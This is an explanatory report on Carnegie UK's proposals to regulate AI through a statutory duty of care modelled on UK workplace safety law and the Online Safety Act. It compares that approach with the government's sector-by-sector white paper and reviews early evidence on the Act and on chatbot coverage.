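# Carnegie UK's proposals for applying duty-of-care regulation to artificial intelligence

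## What is a statutory duty of care, and how did Carnegie UK come to apply it to AI?

Carnegie UK is a charitable foundation set up in 1913 by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie to improve the wellbeing of people in Great Britain and Ireland. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made three short submissions on the regulation of artificial intelligence, two to committees of Parliament and one to the government. It argued that the UK already had a suitable model in its workplace safety law, which gives companies a general duty, enforced by a regulator, to assess and reduce the risks they create. Carnegie UK had spent most of the previous five years making the same argument about social media, and that work influenced the design of the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on harmful material online.

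Three people did most of the work. Lorna Woods is Professor of Internet Law at the University of Essex and a former solicitor. William Perrin, a trustee of Carnegie UK, is a former civil servant who helped to create Ofcom, the communications regulator. Maeve Walsh joined them as an associate of the foundation in autumn 2018. Woods and Perrin began unpaid. Their *Online harm reduction* (April 2019) is the fullest statement of their thinking. The AI submissions name no individual authors, though two give Walsh as the contact.

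### The duty in statute and the duty in negligence

A statutory duty of care, as Carnegie UK uses the term, requires a person or company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from their activities. An Act of Parliament imposes the duty, and a regulator enforces it. The phrase "duty of care" comes from the common law of negligence, which judges developed case by case and which works quite differently.

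Someone who sues in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of the standard of reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage that was not too remote a consequence. A successful claimant gets compensation, so the law acts only after an injury, and only if the injured person brings a case. Woods and Perrin also pointed out that courts are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and that they rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties do, although third parties are the usual source of harm on social media. A woman whose former partner posts intimate images of her on a service she has never joined might find that the service owed her no common-law duty.

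In an Act, Parliament can settle in advance who owes a duty of care, to whom and for what kinds of harm. The regulator can then inspect a company and penalise it for poor precautions before anyone comes to harm. Nobody has to show that a particular failure injured a particular person.

British law usually limits the duty with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company may leave out a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and an employer does not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. That second exception could be wide for a new technology, unless companies must also look for dangers, as a duty to test and assess risk requires.

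Some statutory duties have no regulator behind them, such as the duty in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which makes occupiers of land responsible for their visitors' safety. Carnegie UK's first version of the duty for social media combined a regulator with private lawsuits. Introducing the project in the *Law Gazette*, Perrin wrote that people would have the right to sue and that a regulator would help them avoid having to. By April 2019, he and Woods had dropped the right to sue and instead suggested a "super-complaint", which would let designated bodies bring a suspected breach to the regulator. People would keep their rights under other laws, but enforcement of the new duty would depend entirely on a regulator with the staff and the will to act.

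### Regulating systems

Carnegie UK calls its approach systemic, meaning that it regulates a company's design choices, systems and processes rather than single posts or outputs. Suppose videos promoting self-harm circulate on a social media service. A conventional rule would require the company to remove a video once someone reported it, and the regulator would judge the company video by video. A systemic duty would require the company to find out whether its recommendation system was steering such videos towards teenagers, change the system if so, and check that the change had worked. Some of the videos might stay online but do much less harm.

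Woods and Perrin reasoned that whatever happens on a social media service results from corporate decisions about the software, the terms of service and the money spent on enforcing them. They thought the long argument over whether platforms are publishers was unproductive, and compared platforms with an office, a bar or a theme park, where the owner is responsible for safety. A duty of care was also more practical, since rules about individual items of content are very hard to apply at the scale of social media. In their model process, which came from pollution control, the regulator, the company, users and civil society groups agree on tests for harm. The company runs the tests, spends money to reduce the harm, and tests again. If the harm does not fall, or the company does not cooperate, the regulator can impose sanctions.

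Free-speech campaigners did not accept that this took content out of consideration. Index on Censorship's *The Problems With The Duty of Care* (2021) called the duty a framework for "the proactive censorship of entirely legal content". It objected that the state would stop punishing individuals who broke the law and instead have companies suppress material that nobody had judged illegal. This objection has some merit, because a company must decide what counts as harmful before it can measure whether its system spreads harm, and one that fears a large fine may define harm broadly. Woods answered that changing systems intrudes on speech less than removing content does. That is probably right for many design changes, but it does not settle who defines the harm. The objection also applies to chatbots, because their output is text that people may want to read, but it has little relevance to software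 that controls a machine in a factory.

### From workplace safety to the Online Safety Act

The model for the duty was the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires almost every employer to protect workers and other people affected by its activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act's generality appealed to Perrin and Woods, who reasoned that detailed rules would never keep up with social media companies, which change their software daily. Perrin observed that the Act still works well, although workplaces have changed profoundly since 1974, because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the employer.

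Woods and Perrin had worked together in 2016 on a private member's bill about online abuse with the MP Anna Turley. They approached Carnegie UK in January 2018. *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) dates their first blog posts on the duty of care to February 2018. According to the wiki article *Online Safety Act 2023*, Thompson had proposed a duty of care for internet intermediaries in 2016, and Woods and Perrin made the idea popular in the UK.

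The proposal broadened over its first year. At first it covered only services with more than a million UK users, and protected only those users. The April 2019 version had no minimum size and also protected people who had never signed up to the service. By then the Commons Science and Technology Committee, the Lords Communications Committee, the Labour Party and the children's charity NSPCC had endorsed a statutory duty of care. The government proposed one that same month in its Online Harms White Paper. Carnegie UK's own *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, from December 2019, needed only 60 clauses because it amended the Act that already governed Ofcom.

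The government published its own draft Bill in May 2021. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) wrote in *The Draft Online Safety Bill*, their first analysis of it, that the government had adopted their approach "in part". It had kept the focus on systems, Ofcom as regulator, the risk assessments, the codes of practice and the super-complaints. But it had replaced the single overarching duty with three separate duties, covering illegal content, harm to children and, for the largest or riskiest services only, harm to adults. The draft also left out harm to elections and democracy, disinformation that damages society at large, and much financial fraud. It gave ministers more power over Ofcom than Carnegie UK thought proper, including a power to bring the regulator's codes into line with government policy.

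Carnegie UK repeatedly raised the lack of a general duty in the draft Bill. It told Parliament that the draft's duty of care would "only be partially effective" and asked for a general duty with all the others beneath it. In a rewritten Bill of November 2021, *The Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) proposed a "foundation duty" concerned with harmful company systems, on which the specific duties about illegal content and children would rest. They argued that a broad duty would help to uncover harms and deter companies from "wilfully blind" risk assessments, in which they find no harm and so need take no action.

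The government did not take this up. Carnegie UK found the March 2022 Bill still "too complex", with new concessions mostly added on rather than integrated. Some of its later campaigning succeeded. Davidson (2023), in *Online safety and Carnegie UK*, credits the foundation with a part in amendments on ministers' powers and on small, high-risk platforms. The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library overview, explains that services must run systems and processes to protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from harmful content as well. The Act omits the draft's general duty on content harmful to adults. Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, a limit Woods and Perrin had wanted in 2019.

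This makes the Online Safety Act an awkward precedent for AI. In its AI submissions, Carnegie UK asks for one general duty with sector rules on top, but the government declined to include a general duty in the Act.

### The submissions on AI

Carnegie UK's work on AI began early, with workplace safety law. In May 2018, three months after the first blog posts, Perrin worked with Lord Stevenson of Balmacara on a parliamentary question about whether the duties that the 1974 Act places on suppliers of equipment apply to AI software. The minister, Baroness Buscombe, replied on 5 June that they do. Carnegie UK used the reply the following year, when the Committee on Standards in Public Life was reviewing the use of AI in the public sector. Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dated July, suggested that the committee ask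 government bodies for the risk assessments and tests they had carried out on their AI systems. It also offered Carnegie UK's social media duty as a starting point for any technology that affects its users, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

Carnegie UK made the first of its three later submissions in December 2022, to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. In three pages, Carnegie UK (2022) addressed one of the committee's questions, how AI should be regulated and by which bodies. It proposed using the 1974 Act as the baseline, with each industry's existing regulator taking the lead, and argued that this would make a new AI-specific Act unnecessary. It added that the Online Safety Bill was itself arguably AI regulation for one sector, since it dealt with recommendation algorithms and automated moderation.

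Carnegie UK (2023) responded in June to the white paper, the government's March 2023 plan to leave AI to existing regulators. The seven-page response is the longest of the three and quotes the December text at length. It offers "high-level observations" rather than a line-by-line reply. The main additions are a precautionary principle, drawn from a 2002 statement by a UK government risk group on how to act before the science is settled, and a call to give regulators better funding and stronger powers to cooperate.

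Carnegie UK made its last submission in September 2023, to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It extended its duty-of-care argument to these models and held that the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them should each be accountable for their own choices (Carnegie UK, 2023). Both committees that received its parliamentary submissions had backed the online duty of care in 2019.

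These are consultation responses, and none contains a draft bill. For social media, Carnegie UK had produced a long reference report, a bill of 60 clauses and later a full redraft of the government's text. For AI it wrote a few pages at a time, and it told the Lords committee that it was not the best source of expertise on what large language models can do. It had less to draft partly because it thought existing law already covered most of the issues. But the submissions leave open how a general duty should be worded for AI that people use outside work and which harms it should cover, both of which a bill would have had to specify.

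Carnegie UK closed its online safety programme on the day the Online Safety Act became law. Davidson explained that other organisations were better placed to see the Act through, and that Woods and Walsh would carry on at a new body, the Online Safety Act Network. Walsh now directs the Network, which supports more than 80 civil society organisations, campaigners and academics interested in online safety and AI, according to the Tech Policy Press profile *Maeve Walsh*. Carnegie UK appears to have published nothing on AI regulation since the Lords submission, the latest entry in the archive on its *Online harms resource page*, listed under November 2023. None of the four current programmes on its website is on AI.

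## What duties would AI developers and deployers carry, and would they work?

A company that uses AI may save money while injured workers, misled customers or people who never dealt with it bear part of the cost, which economists call an external cost. In its December 2022 submission on AI governance, Carnegie UK argued that AI needs regulation only where such costs exist, and that governments should try the many ways they already have of dealing with them before "new uncertain models". It favoured a duty covering the company's processes and their outcomes. Under this duty, the company has to look for risks and pay to reduce them, so it takes the cost of harm to others into account when deciding how to use AI.

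The same reasoning applies whether or not the company uses AI, and the 1974 Act already imposes such a duty on employers and their suppliers. Because Carnegie UK thought existing law was sufficient without a new AI Act, it was mainly asking the government to apply an existing duty. Six months later, Carnegie UK was a little less confident and urged ministers to map the gaps in existing law.

A duty of this kind returns only part of the external cost to the company, which pays for reasonable precautions while victims bear any remaining harm. Section 47 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also prevents people from suing over a breach of the Act's general duties, although they can still sue in negligence.

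### What the 1974 Act requires

Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work, including through safe equipment, training and supervision. Section 3 protects others the business may put at risk, such as contractors, visitors and neighbours. Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure the article is safe, do the necessary testing, and tell the buyer which uses it was designed and tested for. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks.

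The main duty in each section applies "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If slowing down a warehouse's robots would cost £60,000 a year and prevent injuries valued at £50,000, the company would probably still have to do it. A breach is a criminal offence even if nobody comes to harm, and under section 40 the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That burden of proof would help a prosecutor in a case about AI, where it may be very hard to show why a model produced a particular output.

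Carnegie UK's main evidence that section 6 covers software is the 2018 parliamentary answer HL8200. The full question, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, asked about AI used in the workplace to control physical things, design articles, and support human decisions that affect health and safety, and whether testing regimes existed for each use. The minister confirmed that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software, but said that it prescribes no particular tests and that suppliers must develop tests sufficient to show that their product is safe.

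In a two-page note to the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, which was looking at AI in the workplace, Carnegie UK (2022) called the government's position "exceptionally clear and comprehensive". The minister stated the principle clearly but did not address the three uses separately. Software that supports decisions is the doubtful case, because the Act defines an article for use at work as plant (machinery, equipment or appliances) or a component of plant, and a program that suggests shift patterns to a manager is not obviously either. The minister's answer does not bind the courts, which could read the definition more narrowly.

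Leaving the tests to suppliers would also be harder on some than on others. Engineers can test a robot arm against established standards, but a large language model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request and can change with each update, so its developer would struggle to show that it is safe in every use. Carnegie UK suggested that the government work towards an international testing institute, independent of AI companies.

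### The Health and Safety Executive's position

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the main regulator under the 1974 Act. In its 2026 statement on AI, HSE interprets the law much as Carnegie UK does, as a set of goals that apply whatever the technology. Companies must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyber attacks. HSE eventually wants AI risk to be "no longer novel" and companies to manage it like any other risk.

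HSE's practical work on AI is at an earlier stage. In 2026/27 it plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, eight years after the minister's answer. The previous version of HSE's statement, from December 2025, did not include this commitment. HSE also plans to evaluate pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets, and to research how relying on AI affects human performance in hazardous industries. Earlier projects dealt with construction, nuclear sites and machinery standards. HSE lists no enforcement action over AI. It also does not mention software that monitors workers or sets their pace, although Carnegie UK said in 2022 that the Act covered such software.

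IOSH, which represents safety professionals, wanted HSE to be one of the key bodies overseeing AI, but observed that agencies like HSE were created for more traditional kinds of work and would have to adapt.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

In September 2023, Carnegie UK proposed dividing responsibility between developers and deployers. Developers would test for safety, be honest about their data, avoid bias in training data and, where necessary, withhold code. Deployers would be responsible for which model they chose and how they used it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 already divides responsibility in roughly this way, with section 6 covering suppliers and sections 2 and 3 covering employers.

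Carnegie UK's example of a deployer's responsibility was the Bridges case of 2020. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty because they had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, though it did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, which the court thought understandable, but the police still had to meet their duty.

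The judgment supports Carnegie UK's view that a deployer cannot leave everything to its supplier. But it rests on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which binds public authorities and would not oblige a private warehouse company to make the same checks. The case also shows that a deployer may be unable to check a system properly if the developer withholds information. Section 6 partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to inform buyers, but it limits suppliers' duties to matters within their control. If a software company adapts a developer's general-purpose model and sells it to a warehouse, the software company and the developer could each say that the other controlled the risk. Carnegie UK did not explain how to divide responsibility along such a chain.

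### One model in a warehouse and at home

Suppose a developer uses a large language model to build a warehouse system. The system tells staff which items to collect and how quickly, and directs robots that work near them.

Under section 6 the developer would have to test for foreseeable dangers, such as sending a worker into a robot's path or setting a pace that injures people's backs. It would have to tell the warehouse company the test conditions, such as how many robots were running, and test again when an update changed the system's behaviour. Carnegie UK was particularly concerned about updates. An Amazon witness had twice told MPs that the company improved its processes "on the fly", and Carnegie UK suggested asking what risk assessments covered such rapid releases. It also wanted to know whether any warehouse software had ever failed a safety test.

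The warehouse company would have to do its own risk assessment under section 2. It might cap the pace, train staff to override instructions, and watch injury rates after the system went live. Section 3 would require it to protect visiting delivery drivers too. The company would be mainly responsible for injuries that followed if it removed a speed limit the developer had recommended, but the developer would bear much of the responsibility if it had never tested how the pace affected workers. The inspector would often come from the local council, because councils enforce the Act in most distribution warehouses.

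If the developer offers the same model as a chatbot to people at home, section 2 does not protect them because they are not its employees, and section 6 does not because it covers people using an article at work. Section 3 might protect them, because the developer is an employer, the chatbot is part of its business, and the section also covers members of the public outside workplaces. If a chatbot endangered a user's health, a regulator could argue that the developer had breached section 3. Carnegie UK did not develop this argument, and HSE describes its work on AI almost entirely in terms of workplaces and the products used in them. Even on the broadest reading, section 3 would not cover financial loss, discrimination or false information that put nobody's health or safety at risk.

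For chatbots, Carnegie UK pointed to consumer protection law in a single sentence. It also noted that data protection law applies to AI. Those laws deal with unfair treatment of customers and misuse of personal data, but neither is designed to make a company test whether a chatbot damages its users' mental health, which leaves a large gap. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, reports that two-thirds of adults use chatbots too, and that children and adults both turn to them for companionship.

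### Does a safety duty suit speech?

The lawyer Graham Smith, a longstanding critic of the online duty of care, has argued that safety law is a poor model for regulating speech. An inspector can recognise an unguarded machine, and everyone agrees that a crushed hand is an injury. Words affect people differently, and readers often disagree about whether the effect was harmful. Deciding what to avoid therefore depends much more on the company's or the regulator's judgment when the duty covers harm from speech than when it covers physical injury. The law also makes the owners of bars and offices responsible for loose floorboards much more readily than for what their customers say to each other, which weakens the comparison with those places.

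Woods and Perrin replied to a related set of objections in 2019, in a passage that Carnegie UK quoted in its response to the white paper. Companies often argued that their technology was too special for ordinary regulation, or too new for anyone to have proved that it caused harm. Woods and Perrin accepted that the evidence on social media mostly showed correlation, but thought governments should act on good evidence without waiting for proof of causation. This is a reasonable answer on the standard of evidence, but it does not address Smith's main point, which is about what counts as harm.

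Woods came closer to answering him in November 2026, when she gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She said that a service's "choice architecture", the way its design steers users, is not neutral, and that companies can fairly be held responsible for it because they control it. But a regulator that examines design choices still needs to know which effects on users it should try to prevent.

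Smith's objection is weaker for chatbots in one respect. A chatbot's words come from the company's own product, while a social media company mostly carries other people's words, so a chatbot company is more like a manufacturer. The disagreement about harm remains. Few people would dispute that an instruction to walk in front of a robot is dangerous, but people may well disagree about whether a chatbot harms a lonely person who talks to it every evening.

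Parliament could settle some of these disputes by defining the harm in legislation. In 2026, for example, Australia's lower house amended a digital duty of care bill so that it would require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence (Telecompaper, *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). Such a definition gives companies more certainty, but lawmakers have to keep adding to it, which Carnegie UK hoped a general duty would avoid.

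### The Online Safety Act's first results

The Online Safety Act is the nearest British test of a safety duty applied to software and speech. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July 2025. In October 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports the Act requires at least every three years. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the children's duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. The measure counts how many children saw such material, not how often each child saw it, so it could miss a fall in repeated exposure.

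Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (May 2026) compares a survey from March and April 2025, before the duties to protect children began, with another from November and December.

| What children aged 11 to 17 recalled from the past four weeks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on Ofcom's list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types, which services should prevent children from seeing | 30% | 31% |
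| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treated the first two rows as unchanged. The fall in the last row may mean that children saw less of the worst material. Among children with social media profiles, the share who recalled being asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%, and more of them faced checks stronger than stating an age. So companies took more of the precautions that Ofcom's codes recommend, but about as many children saw harmful content.

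This does not show that the Act has failed. The second survey took place only four months after the duties began, relied on children's memories and had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether exposure would have risen without the Act. According to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said that pressure from the regulator had brought significant safety improvements, particularly against grooming, but that more change was needed. Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully implemented only by mid-2027.

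Two of the people behind the Act blame the way Ofcom has used it. Woods and Sir Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government produced its Online Harms White Paper, appeared before the Lords committee on 3 November 2026 (the transcript is uncorrected). Wright said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He added that because online harms were multiplying, a lack of progress might not mean failure. Woods said she had made assumptions, perhaps unfounded, about how far the regulator would go without explicit direction in the legislation. Ofcom's codes concentrated on removing content and checking ages, both of which the Act specifically mentions. Woods opposed replacing the regime, partly because companies would have less reason to comply with the present rules while they waited for new ones.

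Ofcom told the Lords that platforms have no obligation to look for illegal content proactively. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Bill, thought the Act's duty to prevent access to such content clearly required them to do so.

Wright and Woods both acknowledged that they were not impartial about the Act. Their explanation also complicates Carnegie UK's case on AI. A general duty is attractive because Parliament does not have to list every risk in advance, but if Woods is right, Ofcom acted mainly on the risks Parliament did list. A single overarching duty, which the Act lacks, might have given Ofcom the confidence to go further, or Ofcom might have been just as cautious. HSE has had a general duty for 50 years and is only now preparing guidance on AI.

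### How far does the Act cover chatbots?

The Online Safety Act applies to "user-to-user" services, where people share content with each other, and to search services. It can cover a chatbot that is part of a social media platform or that searches the web for its answers. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that a standalone chatbot, where one person talks to a model, does not fit neatly into either category. On 16 February 2026, the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content, after people had used an AI chatbot to make sexualised images, including child sexual abuse material.

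The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives ministers the power to do this. Its new section 216A lets them extend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit certain serious offences, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. The power can cover any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and companies that break the resulting rules could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. When the power was still a proposed amendment, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* described it as allowing ministers to amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose.

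The power has no effect on companies until ministers use it. On the day it became law, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope", and in October Woodhouse still listed only user-to-user and search services as covered. Section 216A is also limited to illegal content and criminal offences. It could cover a chatbot that encouraged someone to kill themselves, but probably not one that gave poor medical advice or made a teenager dependent on its companionship.

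Australia went further in November 2026, when its Parliament passed a digital duty of care that applies directly to chatbot providers and to social media, gaming and app companies, as Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reported. These companies must meet minimum safety standards and address risks from their features and tools as well as their content.

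## How does the proposal differ from the white paper's sector-by-sector regulation?

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get a wrong one corrected. The government proposed no new duties for the companies that develop or use AI.

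The principles had no statutory force, so regulators could act on them only through their existing powers. Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, because a chatbot that summarises an article carries very different risks from one that gives medical advice. They thought a regulator that knew its sector would judge those risks best.

A team within government would monitor whether the scheme was working, assess AI risks across the economy, look for gaps and help companies try out new products with regulators. The government also expected, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the principles worked without it.

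### Duties on regulators and duties on companies

The due-regard duty would have fallen on regulators, whereas Carnegie UK's duty of care falls on companies. A public body with a duty of due regard must consider something properly before it makes a decision, but it can still decide either way. Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with an AI system that nobody has tested for bias. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, would have had to consider fairness when deciding what to ask of them. If it had then chosen to ask nothing, it would still have met its duty, and the bank would have had nothing new to do. A statutory duty of care that covered this kind of harm would require the bank to assess the risk and the developer to test the system, even if the FCA had never issued guidance on AI.

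The difference is smaller in closely regulated sectors. Banks already have to treat their customers fairly, and the FCA could enforce that requirement if a bank's AI system treated them unfairly. The difference is greatest for products that no regulator clearly oversees, such as general-purpose chatbots, because nobody would be responsible for applying the white paper's principles to them.

Carnegie UK disagreed with the government mainly about what law regulators would enforce. It agreed that each industry's regulator should keep the lead, and it endorsed the white paper's argument that a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion and undermine the existing ones. Under Carnegie UK's proposal, the industry regulators would examine how companies assess the risks of new AI software, including software that monitors staff.

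### Carnegie UK's objections

In its June 2023 response, Carnegie UK called the government's approach "fundamentally flawed". Ministers expected regulators to deal with risks as they emerged in different sectors and make their approaches consistent afterwards. Carnegie UK described this as "wait and see" and argued that AI was developing so fast that harms would be entrenched long before regulators had gathered enough evidence to act.

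Events in early 2026 lend this some support, since the government promised to regulate chatbots only after the scandal over sexualised images. But "wait and see" is a slightly unfair description, because the government planned to look for new risks. The plan's weakness was that it did not propose to make companies test their systems or report what went wrong, so the government's monitoring team would have depended on what regulators already collected and what companies chose to disclose.

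Carnegie UK also found that the white paper did not mention general laws that protect people in every sector, such as the 1974 Act. It thought this omission encouraged companies to see AI as something new and separate from the products that safety law already covers. The government could have added a reminder with almost no effort, but it would have helped warehouse workers more than people refused a loan, because the Act deals only with health and safety.

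Carnegie UK also complained that regulators would work in isolation. The UK government partly accepted that this was a problem. Companies had told it that the "complex patchwork" of existing law created uncertainty and could stifle innovation, and ministers hoped that five common principles would make regulation more consistent. But each regulator would still interpret the principles for itself, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

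### The precautionary principle

Carnegie UK wanted the government to replace its "pro-innovation" starting point with a precautionary one. It meant the version of the precautionary principle that the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a UK government group, published in 2002. After public alarm in the 1990s over genetically modified foods and BSE, a fatal cattle disease that people could catch from beef, scientists and officials worked out how to handle such risks and explain them to the public.

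Under ILGRA's version, regulators should take precautions when two conditions are both met, on the best scientific advice available in time for the decision:

- There is good reason to believe that harm may occur to human, animal or plant health, or to the environment.
- The science is so uncertain that nobody can assess the risk confidently enough to base a decision on it.

A companion chatbot might meet both conditions. Doctors may have seen users become distressed or dependent on it, without knowing how common this is or whether the chatbot caused it. A warehouse robot would usually fail the uncertainty condition because engineers can measure how hard it hits a person, so an ordinary risk assessment is enough.

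ILGRA's version of the precautionary principle lets an activity go ahead "at risk" while the evidence is incomplete, whereas people often take the principle to mean banning a product until someone proves it safe. The chatbot company could launch its product, but it would have to take precautions, watch for harm, and accept that the regulator might later demand changes. Carnegie UK believed this would help innovation, because the scares of the 1990s had damaged the economy and visible precautions would keep the public's confidence. It pointed out that ILGRA's work had been central to HSE's approach to risk until recently. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for the precautionary principle to guide AI.

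Ministers also warned in the white paper that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, but they differed from Carnegie UK over whether companies should have to take precautions before the evidence was conclusive.

Carnegie UK's historical comparison is less convincing than its principle. It grouped BSE with GM foods and nanotechnology as scares in which scientists had communicated risks badly and the media had amplified them, and it called the reaction to AI a "moral panic" of the same kind. But BSE is a poor example of a moral panic, because it killed more than 170 people in the UK and better communication alone would not have saved them. It is, however, a good argument for taking precautions early.

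ILGRA's conditions cover only health and the environment. A biased loan decision or widespread election disinformation would not meet them, so the government would have to widen the principle before using it to guide AI policy as a whole. Letting activity proceed "at risk" also assumes that a company can change course later. A company can do that with a chatbot on its own servers, but not with a model that the public has already downloaded.

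### Would early rules stifle innovation?

Ministers argued that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances. They drew on a review of technology regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. According to the government's summary, he found that regulating AI too early would risk stifling innovation. But the white paper also cites his view that the UK had only a short time to create the clear rules that would attract AI companies, so he was not asking the government to leave AI alone.

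There was a good case for caution in March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and a detailed statute might soon have been out of date. The Online Safety Act, for example, fits standalone chatbots awkwardly. The risk of becoming outdated is a much stronger argument against detailed rules than against a general duty, which need not mention any particular technology.

Under a general duty, however, a company cannot be sure how much testing is enough until a regulator issues guidance or a court decides a case. A large company can pay lawyers to advise it, but a start-up may delay its product or risk breaching the duty. A light regime might also save UK companies less than ministers hoped, since those selling in the European Union have to meet EU rules anyway. Neither side quantified these effects. The government cited praise from industry, which had an interest in lighter regulation, and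 Carnegie UK did not estimate the economic damage from the food scares.

Carnegie UK disagreed with Vallance most sharply over drones. By its account, he wanted to shift the burden of proof away from operators. The regulator would then have to show that a flight was dangerous, so taxpayers rather than operators would pay for the tests, and the drone could fly in the meantime. Carnegie UK thought this broke the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever creates a risk bears its costs. The same argument applies strongly to AI, because a developer knows far more about its model than any regulator and can test it more cheaply.

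The government answered the consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It now accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but it would legislate only when it was "confident that it is the right thing to do". It thought that acting before it understood the risks would forgo benefits and make it harder to adapt. Waiting is reasonable for a year or two, but the government gave no test for when it would understand the risks well enough, so it could wait indefinitely.

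### Carnegie UK's practical demands

Carnegie UK's practical demands did not depend on the government accepting its general duty, and most needed little or no new law.

In June 2023 four bills before Parliament dealt with algorithms or data: the Online Safety Bill and bills on data protection, digital markets and the media. Reviews of online advertising and product safety were also under way. Carnegie UK asked whether the government had examined these bills and reviews together, to see which harms from AI they would miss and what they would require of regulators. In 2024 the government said it was recruiting a team to assess risks across sectors and would consult on a register of AI risks. This met only part of the request, because a register lists risks without showing which law and regulator cover each one.

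**A legal basis for sharing information.** Suppose a bank, a hospital and an employer all use the same model, and it often misreads text by people whose first language is not English. The bank wrongly refuses some loans, and the FCA receives complaints. The hospital gives some urgent referrals a low priority, and a health inspector notices the delays. The employer rejects qualified applicants, one of whom complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Each case looks like a local mistake, and each regulator might tell the organisation concerned to fix it. Nobody has the evidence that the model is at fault, so the developer goes on supplying it to others.

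The FCA and the ICO might exchange information through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group that also includes Ofcom and the competition regulator. Health regulators and HSE are not members. Carnegie UK praised the forum's research but wanted regulators to have statutory powers to share information, and asked whether the government would also compel them to do so. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment on this to the Online Safety Bill, the minister, Lord Parkinson, replied that Ofcom could already share information with several other regulators. Those powers would not help in this example, because Ofcom does not regulate the bank, the hospital or the employer.

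In 2024 the UK government announced a steering committee of officials and regulators, and an advice service for companies, run through the forum. A committee can spot a pattern across cases if its members are free to discuss them, but regulators often hold information in confidence and need legal authority to share it. If the committee did spot a pattern, someone would still have to raise it with the developer, and Carnegie UK did not say who.

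Carnegie UK wanted a one-off increase in funding, similar to Ofcom's, for the larger regulators that would deal with AI, followed by charges on AI suppliers for the work of assessing and reducing risk. It judged the government's seriousness against its support for Ofcom, which could recruit 300 people on top of about 1,000 existing staff to regulate social media. The Treasury was covering the cost until Ofcom could recover it through fees on the largest companies. Vallance had found that regulators struggled to recruit people with AI skills, and some of them, unlike Ofcom, were tied to public sector pay scales.

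The government offered £10 million in 2024 to build up regulators' AI expertise. At least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, so an equal split would give each about £770,000 at most. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum clearly insufficient and suggested that the government consider an industry levy, much as Carnegie UK had. The committee was content for existing regulators to lead for now, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the regulators' efforts and companies' voluntary commitments fell short.

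Fees would be harder to design for AI than for social media. If a company builds a product on a model that its developer gives away, the regulator would have to decide whether the company or the developer is the supplier. Charging every small software company could also discourage new ones, which is a good reason to copy Ofcom and charge only the largest companies.

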